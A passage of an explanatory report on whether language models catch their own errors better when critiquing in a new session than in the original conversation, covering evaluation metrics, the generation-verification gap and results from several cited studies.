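# Detecting a language model's errors by critique in a separate context, compared with self-critique

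## Same-context and separate-context critique, and how each is measured

Large language models make mistakes such as wrong sums, false statements and bugs in code. One simple way to look for these mistakes is to have a language model criticise the answer. A user can ask the model to check its answer in the same conversation, or paste the question and answer into a new conversation and ask there whether the answer is right. The same model does the checking in both cases, but the text it is given differs.

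*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compares critique in a new conversation to code review by a programmer who did not write the code, and to editing by someone who did not draft the manuscript. How far the similarity extends is an empirical question that depends on how many errors the new conversation catches that the original one misses. The relevant studies use "self-critique" for several different set-ups, so it helps to specify what the model can see in each.

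### Contexts, sessions and turns

A language model draws on its weights and its context window when it writes. The weights are billions of numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the context window as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic measures the window's limit in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the limit for its larger models is one million.

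A conversation consists of user turns, which hold what the person or the person's software sends, and assistant turns, which hold what the model writes back. According to the documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, software joins these messages into a single sequence for the model, with special markers showing whose message is whose. These markers are the clearest sign that a sentence is the model's own, and if the same sentence is moved into a user turn, it is labeled as the user's.

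Nothing from a conversation stays in the model between turns either. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer's program or OpenAI's servers must supply the earlier messages again with each new one. A session is one such conversation with its accumulated text. A new session uses the same weights, so the model still has everything it learned in training, including its misconceptions, but it no longer has the earlier instructions, drafts and reasoning, or the label that marked the answer as its own.

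How much context a separate critique removes depends on the model. Many models now write out their reasoning ("thinking") before they answer. Anthropic's API keeps this reasoning in the conversation by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and removes it for earlier ones. When a user writes "check your answer", a newer Opus model therefore has both its answer and its earlier reasoning in context, while an older one has the answer without the reasoning. Results for the older models may not apply to the newer ones.

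A new chat in a consumer product can also include information from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a memory that draws on all of a user's past conversations. Even a temporary chat can use existing memories, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, unless the user chooses the unpersonalized setting before the first message. When someone pastes an answer into a new chat, ChatGPT may therefore also receive part of the conversation that produced it. Developers who send their own requests can avoid this by leaving out the earlier messages.

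### Who checks the answer

The generator is the model that produces an answer, and the critic is the model that judges an answer or looks for flaws in it. They can be the same model in the same session, the same model in two sessions, or two different models.

| Kind of critique | Who the critic is | What the critic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Same-context critique | The same model, in the same session | The question, the answer marked as its own turn, and the rest of the conversation |
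| Separate-context critique | The same model, in a new session | The answer and usually the question, without the conversation |
| Cross-model critique | A different model, in a new session | The answer and usually the question, without the conversation |

Separate-context critique is also called out-of-context critique. It is unrelated to "out-of-context reasoning", which refers to a model's use of facts from its training that do not appear in its prompt.

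The "usually" in the table matters because a critic in a separate context may not see the original request. In the experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one critic in a new session received only the finished text, while another also received the request that had led to it. A critic without the request cannot tell whether a program does what the user wanted, although it can still find a contradiction or a crash. Song acknowledges that the text-only critic lacks both the conversation and the request, so any difference between it and the same-session critic could come from either. A cleaner test gives both critics the request.

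Cross-model critique changes the model as well as the context. A different model has different weights and probably misses different errors, but it may also be stronger. Song makes this point about the paper's own comparisons, none of which isolates the effect of using a different model.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The context gap is the difference in error detection between separate-context and same-context critique by the same model. It is distinct from the generation-critique gap, which is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. For example, a model that is much better at checking proofs than at writing them has a large generation-critique gap.

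A model can have a generation-critique gap without a context gap, or the reverse. The proof-checking model has a large generation-critique gap, but it might check equally well in the old conversation and in a new one, in which case it has no context gap. A model that judges no better than it writes might still miss its own error in the original conversation and catch it in a new one. Evidence that "verification is easier than generation" is therefore of little use in deciding whether to open a new session.

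The share of questions a model answers correctly can't be compared directly with the share of answers it judges correctly to measure the generation-critique gap, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no judgements right but hardly ever solves an equation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) put the two tasks on one scale. They took two answers from a model, let the model's own judgement pick the better one, and compared the picked answers with the model's average answer. If the picks are no better than average, the model's judgement hasn't helped it find better answers.

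Measuring the context gap requires judging the same answers in both contexts. The term "self-critique" is misleading here, because a typical self-critique benchmark already puts the answer in a new prompt. Saunders and colleagues give the critic a passage, a question and an answer, and ask whether there are any critiques of the answer. They don't state who wrote it. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) go further and present the answer as someone else's. For mathematics problems, their prompt casts the critic as a school teacher reviewing a student's work, and includes five worked examples of such reviews before the answer. They call this self-critique when the critic model also wrote the answer.

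Both papers measured what this report calls separate-context critique by the same model. Luo and colleagues report that models judged their own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, at roughly the level of guessing. Because the models judged these answers in a new context, the poor result cannot be explained by the model defending its answer in the original conversation. These scores also cannot be used to calculate a context gap, since there is no same-context score to subtract.

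### Recall, precision and false alarms

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. In the same conversation, the critic flags 10 answers as wrong, of which 6 are wrong and 4 are correct. In a new session, the critic flags 28, of which 12 are wrong and 16 are correct.

Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags: 6 out of 20 for the same-context critic, 12 out of 20 for the separate-context one. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, so 6 out of 10 against 12 out of 28. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

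F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and lies closer to the lower of them. A flag on a correct answer is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that get one. Accuracy counts every right verdict, whether on a wrong answer or a correct one.

| | Same-context critic | Separate-context critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
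| Recall | 30% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 43% |
| F1 | 40% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% |

The separate-context critic finds twice as many errors and has the higher F1. It is tempting to conclude that the new session has made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but these figures do not show that. Imagine that the critic rates every answer for how likely it is to be correct, and that the ratings fall into three bands:

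- low: 6 wrong answers and 4 correct ones
- middle: 6 wrong and 12 correct
- high: 8 wrong and 64 correct

The critic produces the first column of the table if it flags only the low band, and the second if it flags the low and middle bands. The ratings are identical in both cases, and only how readily the critic objects has changed. An instruction to be stricter might have had the same effect in the old conversation.

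AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this dependence on the critic's threshold for flagging an answer. It is the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A critic that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The three bands above give an AUROC of 0.715 regardless of which ones the critic flags. A difference in AUROC between same-context and separate-context critique would therefore be much better evidence of improved discrimination than a difference in recall or F1.

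Computing it, though, requires ratings and not just verdicts. Saunders and colleagues derived theirs from the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" when the prompt asked whether an answer had flaws. They also note that when a measure compares answers to different questions, a critic can do well merely by recognising which questions are hard. This is one reason they had the model choose between two answers to the same question. A study that reports only verdicts should at least report the false-alarm rate alongside the recall.

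Some of these measures also depend on the proportion of wrong answers in the test set. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers were wrong instead of 20, and the separate-context critic still had 60% recall and 20% false alarms. Its precision would rise from 43% to 75% and its F1 from 50% to 67%, but a useless critic that flags everything would also reach an F1 of 67% on that set. Accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. In the original example, a critic that never flags anything is right 80% of the time, more often than the separate-context critic. Luo and colleagues balance their benchmark, with 1,617 correct and 1,617 incorrect answers, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. As a result, the critic faces far more errors than it might in ordinary use.

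Reviews of long texts are harder to score. A document has no fixed number of correct places that a critic could flag by mistake, so there is no obvious false-alarm rate, and studies tend to use precision, recall and F1 instead. Each of the critic's remarks must also be checked against the known errors. In Song's experiment, a program did this based on how close the remark was to the error's line, how many words the two descriptions shared, and whether the error types agreed. Under such a rule, a real flaw missing from the experimenter's list counts as a false alarm, and a correct remark in unexpected words can count as a miss. The comparison between critics is therefore more meaningful than their absolute scores, provided the rule treats all critics alike.

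### Natural and planted errors

Song put five planted errors in each of 30 texts, so the experimenter has a list of them. A natural error is one that a model made by itself. Papers call a natural error "on-policy" when the model that made it also judges it.

The advantage of planting errors is control. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) places a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's turn or the model's own, keeping everything else the same. If the model corrects the statement in the user's turn but not in its own, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure. Tsui's blind spot rate is the proportional fall in correction from the user's turn to the model's own.

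The drawback is that a planted error may be nothing like the mistakes the model makes. It can be too easy to find, as the sum is, or too hard. Saunders and colleagues, for example, paid people to write summaries with flaws that readers would take a long time to find. A more important problem for the context gap is that the conversation contains no reasoning that led to the planted error. If same-context critics miss errors because their own earlier reasoning persuades them, planted errors are a poor test of that effect.

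Natural errors avoid that problem, but misses are harder to interpret. The critic has the same weights as the model that made the error, so whatever caused the error may still be present in the new session. When the critic misses such an error, it may lack the relevant knowledge or may have failed to use it, and the miss alone does not show which. Tsui prefers planted errors for this reason, though one test set in *Self-Correction Bench* takes genuine mistakes from solutions that a language model wrote and inserts them into the turns of the models under test, so the errors are natural but not the critic's own.

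Tsui also scores correction rather than detection, since a model passes if it reaches the correct final answer. A model can notice an error and still fail because it cannot work out the right answer, or it can pass by solving the problem again without identifying the error. Correction rates can therefore overstate or understate detection rates. Saunders and colleagues train and test these abilities as separate tasks: saying whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, and writing a better answer. Luo and colleagues score only the first, so a critic gets full marks for calling a wrong answer wrong even if its stated reason is invalid.

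## Why a second context might catch errors, and which errors it should miss

If a critic in a new session catches an error made by a generator with the same weights, either judging an answer is easier than producing it, or the different text in the critic's context helped it catch the error.

### Checking can be easier than solving

The first explanation, as Saunders and colleagues put it, is that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They compare this to P and NP, two classes of problems in complexity theory. Roughly, a computer can quickly solve any problem in P, and it can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

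A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking a route only requires following it once, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment on this problem with a small language model, Pythia-1B. After the model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its output probabilities separated the two almost perfectly on new networks. However, it could not generate a single valid route, even for the networks in its training set.

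A critic starts with a candidate answer, so it doesn't have to search for one as a generator does. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that this search is the extra work in solving a problem rather than checking an answer, since anyone with a checker can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues mention hashes, short codes that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. Checking a hash means computing it again, so it may be no easier than producing one, but recovering the data from the hash is far harder than checking a guess. Checking can even be harder than producing when a question has many right answers, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). For example, it is easy to produce two networks with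 different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but telling whether two given networks differ in structure can be much harder.

A route is as easy to check in the old conversation as in a new one, though, so something else must explain any difference in how many errors the model catches in each.

### What removing the conversation changes

Song describes the change of context with conditional probabilities. A critic in a new session draws its findings from P(findings | artifact), where the artifact is the text under review. A critic in the original conversation draws them from P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of the conversation that produced the artifact.

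A language model generates each word based on the text before it. Suppose the original context contains a confident answer and a page of reasoning for it. A review that approves the answer is then a more likely continuation than one that rejects it, at least if the model was trained on text by writers who mostly stand by what they have just written. A critic that doesn't see the original context has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with, and may work through the problem afresh.

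The notation fits the opposite result equally well, because G can also contain useful evidence. If the generator dropped a minus sign in its reasoning and its answer is a single number, the mistake is visible in the old conversation but not in the new one. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

### The same weights and the same beliefs

Saunders and colleagues also raise the main objection to self-critique, which is that a model able to recognize a flaw could perhaps have avoided it. They trained one model to both answer and critique, and expected any information the generator had about its mistakes to be available to the critic too. If so, it is unclear why the generator would make a mistake that the critic can recognize.

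The objection assumes that a model uses everything it knows each time it answers. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is a counterexample. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tests the assumption on less artificial tasks by comparing how often models revised wrong answers with how often they revised correct ones. On MalAlgoQA, a task with objectively right answers, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. On IMDb, a subjective rating task, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

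The MalAlgoQA result looks like error detection, but a model that just answered each question again might show a similar pattern, because its answers probably vary more on questions it finds hard. Accuracy also hardly changed after the revisions. So the figures are evidence against the strong form of the objection, that a model never has any sign that its answer is wrong, but they don't show that the model can identify the error.

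Facts are a harder test, since there is often nothing to recalculate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. After very little training on a fact, the models could neither verify nor state it. They learned to verify it first, and for a time some could verify well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. With enough training, they could usually do both.

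Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in deployed models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. So the same model can fail to produce an answer that it would judge correctly. But the researchers supplied the false scores, so the 88% doesn't measure GPT 5.4's recall on its own errors, which probably seem more plausible to it.

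In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fact with a new version and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. A new session would not prevent this, because the outdated fact is still in the weights. For facts, more reasoning left the deployed models' answer accuracy and overall verification accuracy about the same.

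### A formal link between generating and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model whose probabilities make a poor judge of validity must also generate errors. They build the judge from the model itself: it accepts a response if the model's probability for that response is above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Their Theorem 1 is

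err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the model's generation error rate, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the question "is it valid?" For a prompt c, V_c is the set of valid responses and E_c is the set of wrong ones. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. The threshold is 1 / min|E_c|.

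The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives responses above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge gets 20% of its test items wrong and δ is zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

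The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately:

- If the judge accepts a wrong response, the model gives that response more than the threshold probability, and so generates it at least that often.
- If the judge rejects valid responses, the model has given each of them very little probability. A calibrated model still gives the responses below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does, so wrong responses must take up most of the rest.

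The theorem assumes error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to raise error rates, but they do not formally analyze misconceptions that a model copies from its training text. The argument for a small δ applies to base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. The judge's test is also artificial, because half its items come from the training distribution and the other half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random.

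That last assumption matters a great deal for self-critique, because a judge that rejects nearly all random errors can still accept all of the generator's own. Suppose the training data always give the right birthday, but the model assigns 50% probability to each person's right date and 50% to one particular wrong date. The threshold is 1/364, so the judge accepts both dates. It rejects the other 363 wrong dates, and therefore misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test items. But the model generates the wrong date half the time, and the judge accepts it every time.

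A real critic can do better than this judge, because it can reason about an answer instead of just looking up its probability. The theorem also doesn't apply to the context gap, because the generator and the judge both work from the same prompt c. Including the whole conversation in c would give a bound for that case, but the theorem still wouldn't relate a judge that is given the conversation to one that isn't.

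Some errors fall outside the framework. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody can see the mistake from the question and answer alone. A critic in a new session can't see it either if the user's meaning was clear only from an earlier message.

### Slips and false beliefs

These arguments apply to different errors. Call an error a slip if the weights contain what the model needed for the right answer but this attempt went wrong, as when it drops a minus sign. Call it a false belief if the weights themselves favor the wrong answer, as with a common misconception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic in a new session catches 70% of slips and 5% of false beliefs. If s is the share of errors that are slips,

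recall = 0.70 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

The context gap also depends on how many errors the critic in the original conversation catches. Suppose it catches only 30% of slips, because it often accepts its earlier reasoning, and the same 5% of mistaken beliefs.

| Slips as a share of errors | Recall in a new session | Recall in the same conversation | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.5% | 27.5% | 36 points |
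| 60% | 44% | 20% | 24 points |
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 4 points |

The critic's ability is the same in every row. Two studies of the same method could therefore report recalls of 63.5% and 11.5% without contradicting each other, if one tested it on long calculations and the other on misconceptions.

The mix may depend on the generator as well as the task. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each reviewed their own drafts of programs, with opposite outcomes. The paper suggests that Claude had already checked more of its work while writing, leaving little for a reviewer to catch. Without a review, Claude took 86.2 seconds per task and GPT-5.5 took 38.5. Time is only indirect evidence of checking, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, separate-context critique would help less with models that check their work as they write.

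Some errors fit neither category. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The model was apparently guessing, so it had neither a firm false belief nor knowledge that a new session could apply. A critic could still flag such an answer as unsupported, but it couldn't tell whether the guess was right.

### What a second review adds

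Two reviews that each have a recall of 44% would together find 1 − 0.56² = 69% of the errors only if they were independent, meaning that the second was as likely to catch an error the first missed as one the first caught.

The model with two kinds of error gives a lower figure. Out of 100 errors, 60 are slips and 40 are beliefs. The first review catches 42 slips and 2 beliefs, leaving 18 slips and 38 beliefs. The second catches 70% of the remaining slips and 5% of the remaining beliefs, which adds 14.5 errors on average and brings the total to 58.5%. The second reviewer is as good as the first but catches a smaller share of the errors it reviews, because about two thirds of them are beliefs.

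| Number of reviews | Recall if reviews were independent | Recall with slips and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 76% |

With two reviews, the shortfall equals the variance in how likely each error is to be caught. In this example, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.101, which is the 10-point gap between 69% and 58.5%. Any variation in difficulty produces some shortfall, so a shortfall doesn't prove that the missed errors are false beliefs. Song's combined reviews also caught fewer errors than independent reviews would have, even though the errors were planted.

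### Predictions to test

If the distinction is right, the context gap should be large for slips and close to zero for false beliefs. Luo and colleagues found near-chance self-critique on TruthfulQA, which fits the low recall expected for false beliefs but is not evidence about the gap. Repeated reviews by the same model should find fewer new errors each time, and the decline should come sooner where false beliefs cause more of the errors. A different model might catch more of the remaining errors, provided it doesn't share the beliefs behind them.

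Testing the first two predictions requires sorting the errors without relying on the critic. One option is to ask the original question again in many new sessions, without showing the first answer. Slips should mostly disappear, while false beliefs should recur.

Sorting errors into slips and beliefs would be imperfect. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. An error can evidently recur because of a poor method, and a critic with a better method might catch it. If new sessions also caught many more of the recurring errors than the original conversation did, the distinction between slips and beliefs would not reliably predict when a new session helps.

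## Whether models judge answers better than they produce them

The theory leaves open how much better language models are at judging answers than at producing them, or whether they are better at all. The comparison of picked answers with average ones that Saunders and colleagues devised at OpenAI is one way to measure this, and later studies use close variants of it. It draws on three of the tasks that they trained their model to do:

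- G, for generator: answer the question
- D, for discriminator: say whether an answer contains a flaw
- C, for critique: describe a flaw in the answer

### Choosing the better of two answers

The model writes two answers to the same question. To measure D, the researchers have the model estimate how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and they keep the answer with the lower estimate. To measure C, they have the model write a critique of each answer. A person, or a program if the task has a known solution, then decides whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer judged less flawed. G is the average quality of the answers without selection.

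Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its two answers are independent. Both are right in 36% of pairs and both are wrong in 16%, so the choice between them makes no difference in these pairs. The remaining 48% are mixed pairs, with one right answer and one wrong. Suppose also that the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of mixed pairs, and the critiques lead to the right answer in 70%.

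| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection (G) | 60% |
| By critiques (C) | 36 + 0.7 × 48 = 69.6% |
| By the discriminator (D) | 36 + 0.8 × 48 = 74.4% |
| By a perfect judge | 84% |

The GD gap is the amount by which D exceeds G, here 14.4 points. The GC gap is 9.6 points, and the CD gap, by which the discriminator beats the critiques, is 4.8. GD and GC are both versions of the generation-critique gap. If the model is right with probability p, and its judgement picks the right answer in a share q of mixed pairs, then

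gap = 2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

The gap therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as its judgement. A model that is right 95% of the time, with the same 80% success on mixed pairs, has a gap of only 2.9 points, because it rarely gives one right answer and one wrong one. A false belief that leads to the same wrong answer every time never produces a mixed pair, so this test measures how well a model detects slips much more than how well it detects false beliefs.

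### Recognizing a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues mainly had models summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They also used four synthetic tasks, which a program could score. The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap varied by task.

| Task | What the critique must point out | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
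| Summarization | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetizing a list of words | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Negative |
| RACE: several reading-comprehension questions on one passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

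A positive CD gap means the model can distinguish bad answers from good ones more reliably than it can explain what is wrong. The model may have knowledge that it doesn't put into words. But Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the discriminator may rely on clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style typical of people whose summaries tend to be weak. In either case, a critic that gives only a verdict might catch errors that a written critique would miss, but the user would not learn what they were.

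The negative gaps are probably due to the way C was scored. The program threw out invalid critiques, so the model could propose a flaw it had little confidence in and benefit if it happened to be right. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear without this advantage, which the discriminator lacked, but did not test this.

Larger models wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticize. Labelers, who were paid to judge the summaries, found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and over 30% of the strongest model's. The flaws that remained in larger models' summaries were also harder for other models to describe. The models had to write a critique whether or not they saw a flaw, so the share of helpful critiques doesn't measure false alarms. The CD gap in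 summarization did not shrink with scale, which suggests that discrimination improved about as much as critique did.

These summarization results rely on human judgement, and people missed many flaws. Labelers found deliberately planted, hard-to-detect flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. They found something to criticize in 54% of the model's ordinary summaries without critiques and in 78% with them. If labelers regularly miss some kinds of flaw, a discriminator trained on their verdicts will learn to miss them too, and the same labelers will then score the discriminator as correct. That could make the CD gap look larger than it is.

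### The probability that an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models rate single answers instead of choosing between two. They sampled an answer from a model, put it in a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked the model whether it was true or false. The rating is the probability the model gives to "true", which they call P(True). They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage.

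Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were substantially more accurate than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that judging improves faster than answering. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the models' ratings were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

Some of this gain may come from recognizing hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. A critic that approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one raises accuracy from 50% overall to 90% among the approved answers. This critic could not pick the better of two answers to the same question, so testing critics on that choice avoids the problem. Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can learn to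 recognize hard questions. They trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

A critic like this is still useful to someone who only wants a warning about unreliable answers, but its warnings are weaker evidence that it has found anything wrong with the answers themselves.

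### Harder wrong answers

Models look much better at judging when the wrong answers are easy to reject. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each dataset had two versions, one for writing a response and one for choosing the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse at choosing. Both models did so on 7.

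These results are often relevant to claims that models "generate better than they understand", but they don't show a negative generation-critique gap. Suppose people write an acceptable response 80% of the time and choose correctly 95% of the time, while a model scores 85% and 90%. The model fits the paradox because it writes better than people do and chooses less accurately, but it still scores higher at choosing than at writing.

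A second experiment in the paper is more relevant to self-critique. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy remained high. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a related pattern, in which models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

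In self-critique, the wrong answers are ones that were plausible enough for the model to write. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this case directly. They had a model write several answers to a question and choose the best, then compared its choice with a random pick from the same set. They tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, but left GPT-4-turbo out of the instruction-following test.

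Only two gains were statistically significant, both on trivia. Llama 2 70B improved from 53.2% to 56.4%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. Averaged over all the models, choosing lowered trivia accuracy by about one percentage point. Neither more worked examples nor examples with reasoning reliably helped the Llama 2 chat models.

However, Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that choosing is no better than a random pick, and failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true. The strongest models chose slightly better than random on nearly every task. They also had less room to improve. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right, so even choosing well would add little.

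When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models were far better at choosing the right answer. This is good evidence that the models had struggled because their own errors were plausible, not because of the task's format. Training may also explain part of the difference from Saunders and colleagues' results, since they trained their models on many examples of judging and Jiang's team relied on prompts.

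### Differences by task and model size

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, generalized the measure. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model rate every answer, and kept those with high ratings. For a generator f and a verifier g, which may be the same model, they define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average score of f's answers. û_g is the verifier's rating of an answer, and w turns that rating into a weight. In most of their experiments, the weight is 1 for an answer they keep and 0 for one they discard, so J(f[w(û_g)]) is the average score of the answers they keep.

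An accurate generator leaves little room for improvement, so they also define a relative gap. They divide each question's gain by the largest possible gain, then average over questions. In the example with 60% accuracy, the discriminator gains 14.4 of the 40 available points, or 36%.

On two sets of mathematics problems, small models generally had no gap. With one method, in which the model reasons and then gives a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not.

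The rise in the relative gap does not by itself show that larger models discriminate better, because the gap can rise while the critic's error rates stay the same. For example, a critic might accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones from any generator. The relative gap would then be 9% for a generator that is right 20% of the time and 29% for one that is right 80% of the time. But a critic may have to improve just to keep the same error rates, because stronger generators make subtler mistakes. Song and colleagues found evidence of this when they varied the critic and generator separately. The gap grew with the size of the critic and shrank with the size of the generator.

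The type of task made a large difference too. The table gives results for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| Parameters | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
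| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On factual questions, the models gained almost nothing by judging their own answers. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or did not. The trivia results in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* are similar. The better trivia results with P(True) may come from models recognizing hard questions, which doesn't help them choose between answers to the same question.

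Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but this helps only models that can carry out the check, and only the largest models benefited. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen mathematical solutions being checked in their training data, but not sudoku grids.

The gap also depended on how models were asked to judge. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, it ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points across three ways of eliciting a judgement, and reached 7.7 points when an answer had to pass two of them. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot judge. Models were also clearly biased towards approval. When they marked their own answers out of ten, the most common mark was ten.

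### Newer models

All of these measurements used models from 2024 or earlier, and most predate the training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Davidson and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, on facts from 2002 to 2024: stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. People write a great deal about stock-index closing prices and very little about winning lottery numbers.

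As with the invented facts, the models needed less text to verify a fact than to state it. They could both state and verify stock prices from earlier years than basketball scores, and they never fully managed both for lottery numbers. A generation-critique gap for facts may therefore occur mainly in moderately well-covered subjects.

GPT 5.4 was better at verifying basketball scores than at stating them, while *Mind the Gap* found almost no difference between the two abilities on factual tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because the models in *Mind the Gap* judged their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores.

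Smaller models distilled from larger ones had wider gaps. More reasoning mainly changed how often models accepted statements. GPT 5.4 accepted more statements, both true and false, while Gemini 3 became less biased towards acceptance. A GPT 5.4 critic that reasons for longer might therefore flag fewer factual errors.

The older results for mathematics may not carry over to reasoning models. Checking an answer while writing it would raise G and could shrink the gap even if the model had become a better judge, so a small gap would not necessarily mean poor judgement. This evidence does not show how large the gap now is for mathematics and code.

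### The missing comparison

These experiments did not measure the context gap, because none compared critique in the original conversation with critique in a new one. The models in Kadavath and colleagues' study did not even have an explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's.

The same method could measure how a separate context affects a model's judgment of its own answers. The model would rate each answer twice, once at the end of the conversation that produced it and once in a new session. Researchers could then take pairs of one right and one wrong answer and compare how often the right one got the higher rating in each setting. If the original conversation makes a model defend its mistakes, the right answer should get the higher rating more often in the new session.

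## Self-critique on TruthfulQA, mathematics and code

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories that were written to elicit them. One question is "All Mexicans are members of what Church?" The reference answer is that there is no such church, but a model trained on human text may well name the Roman Catholic Church. Misconceptions learned this way should make TruthfulQA hard for self-critique, even in a new session.

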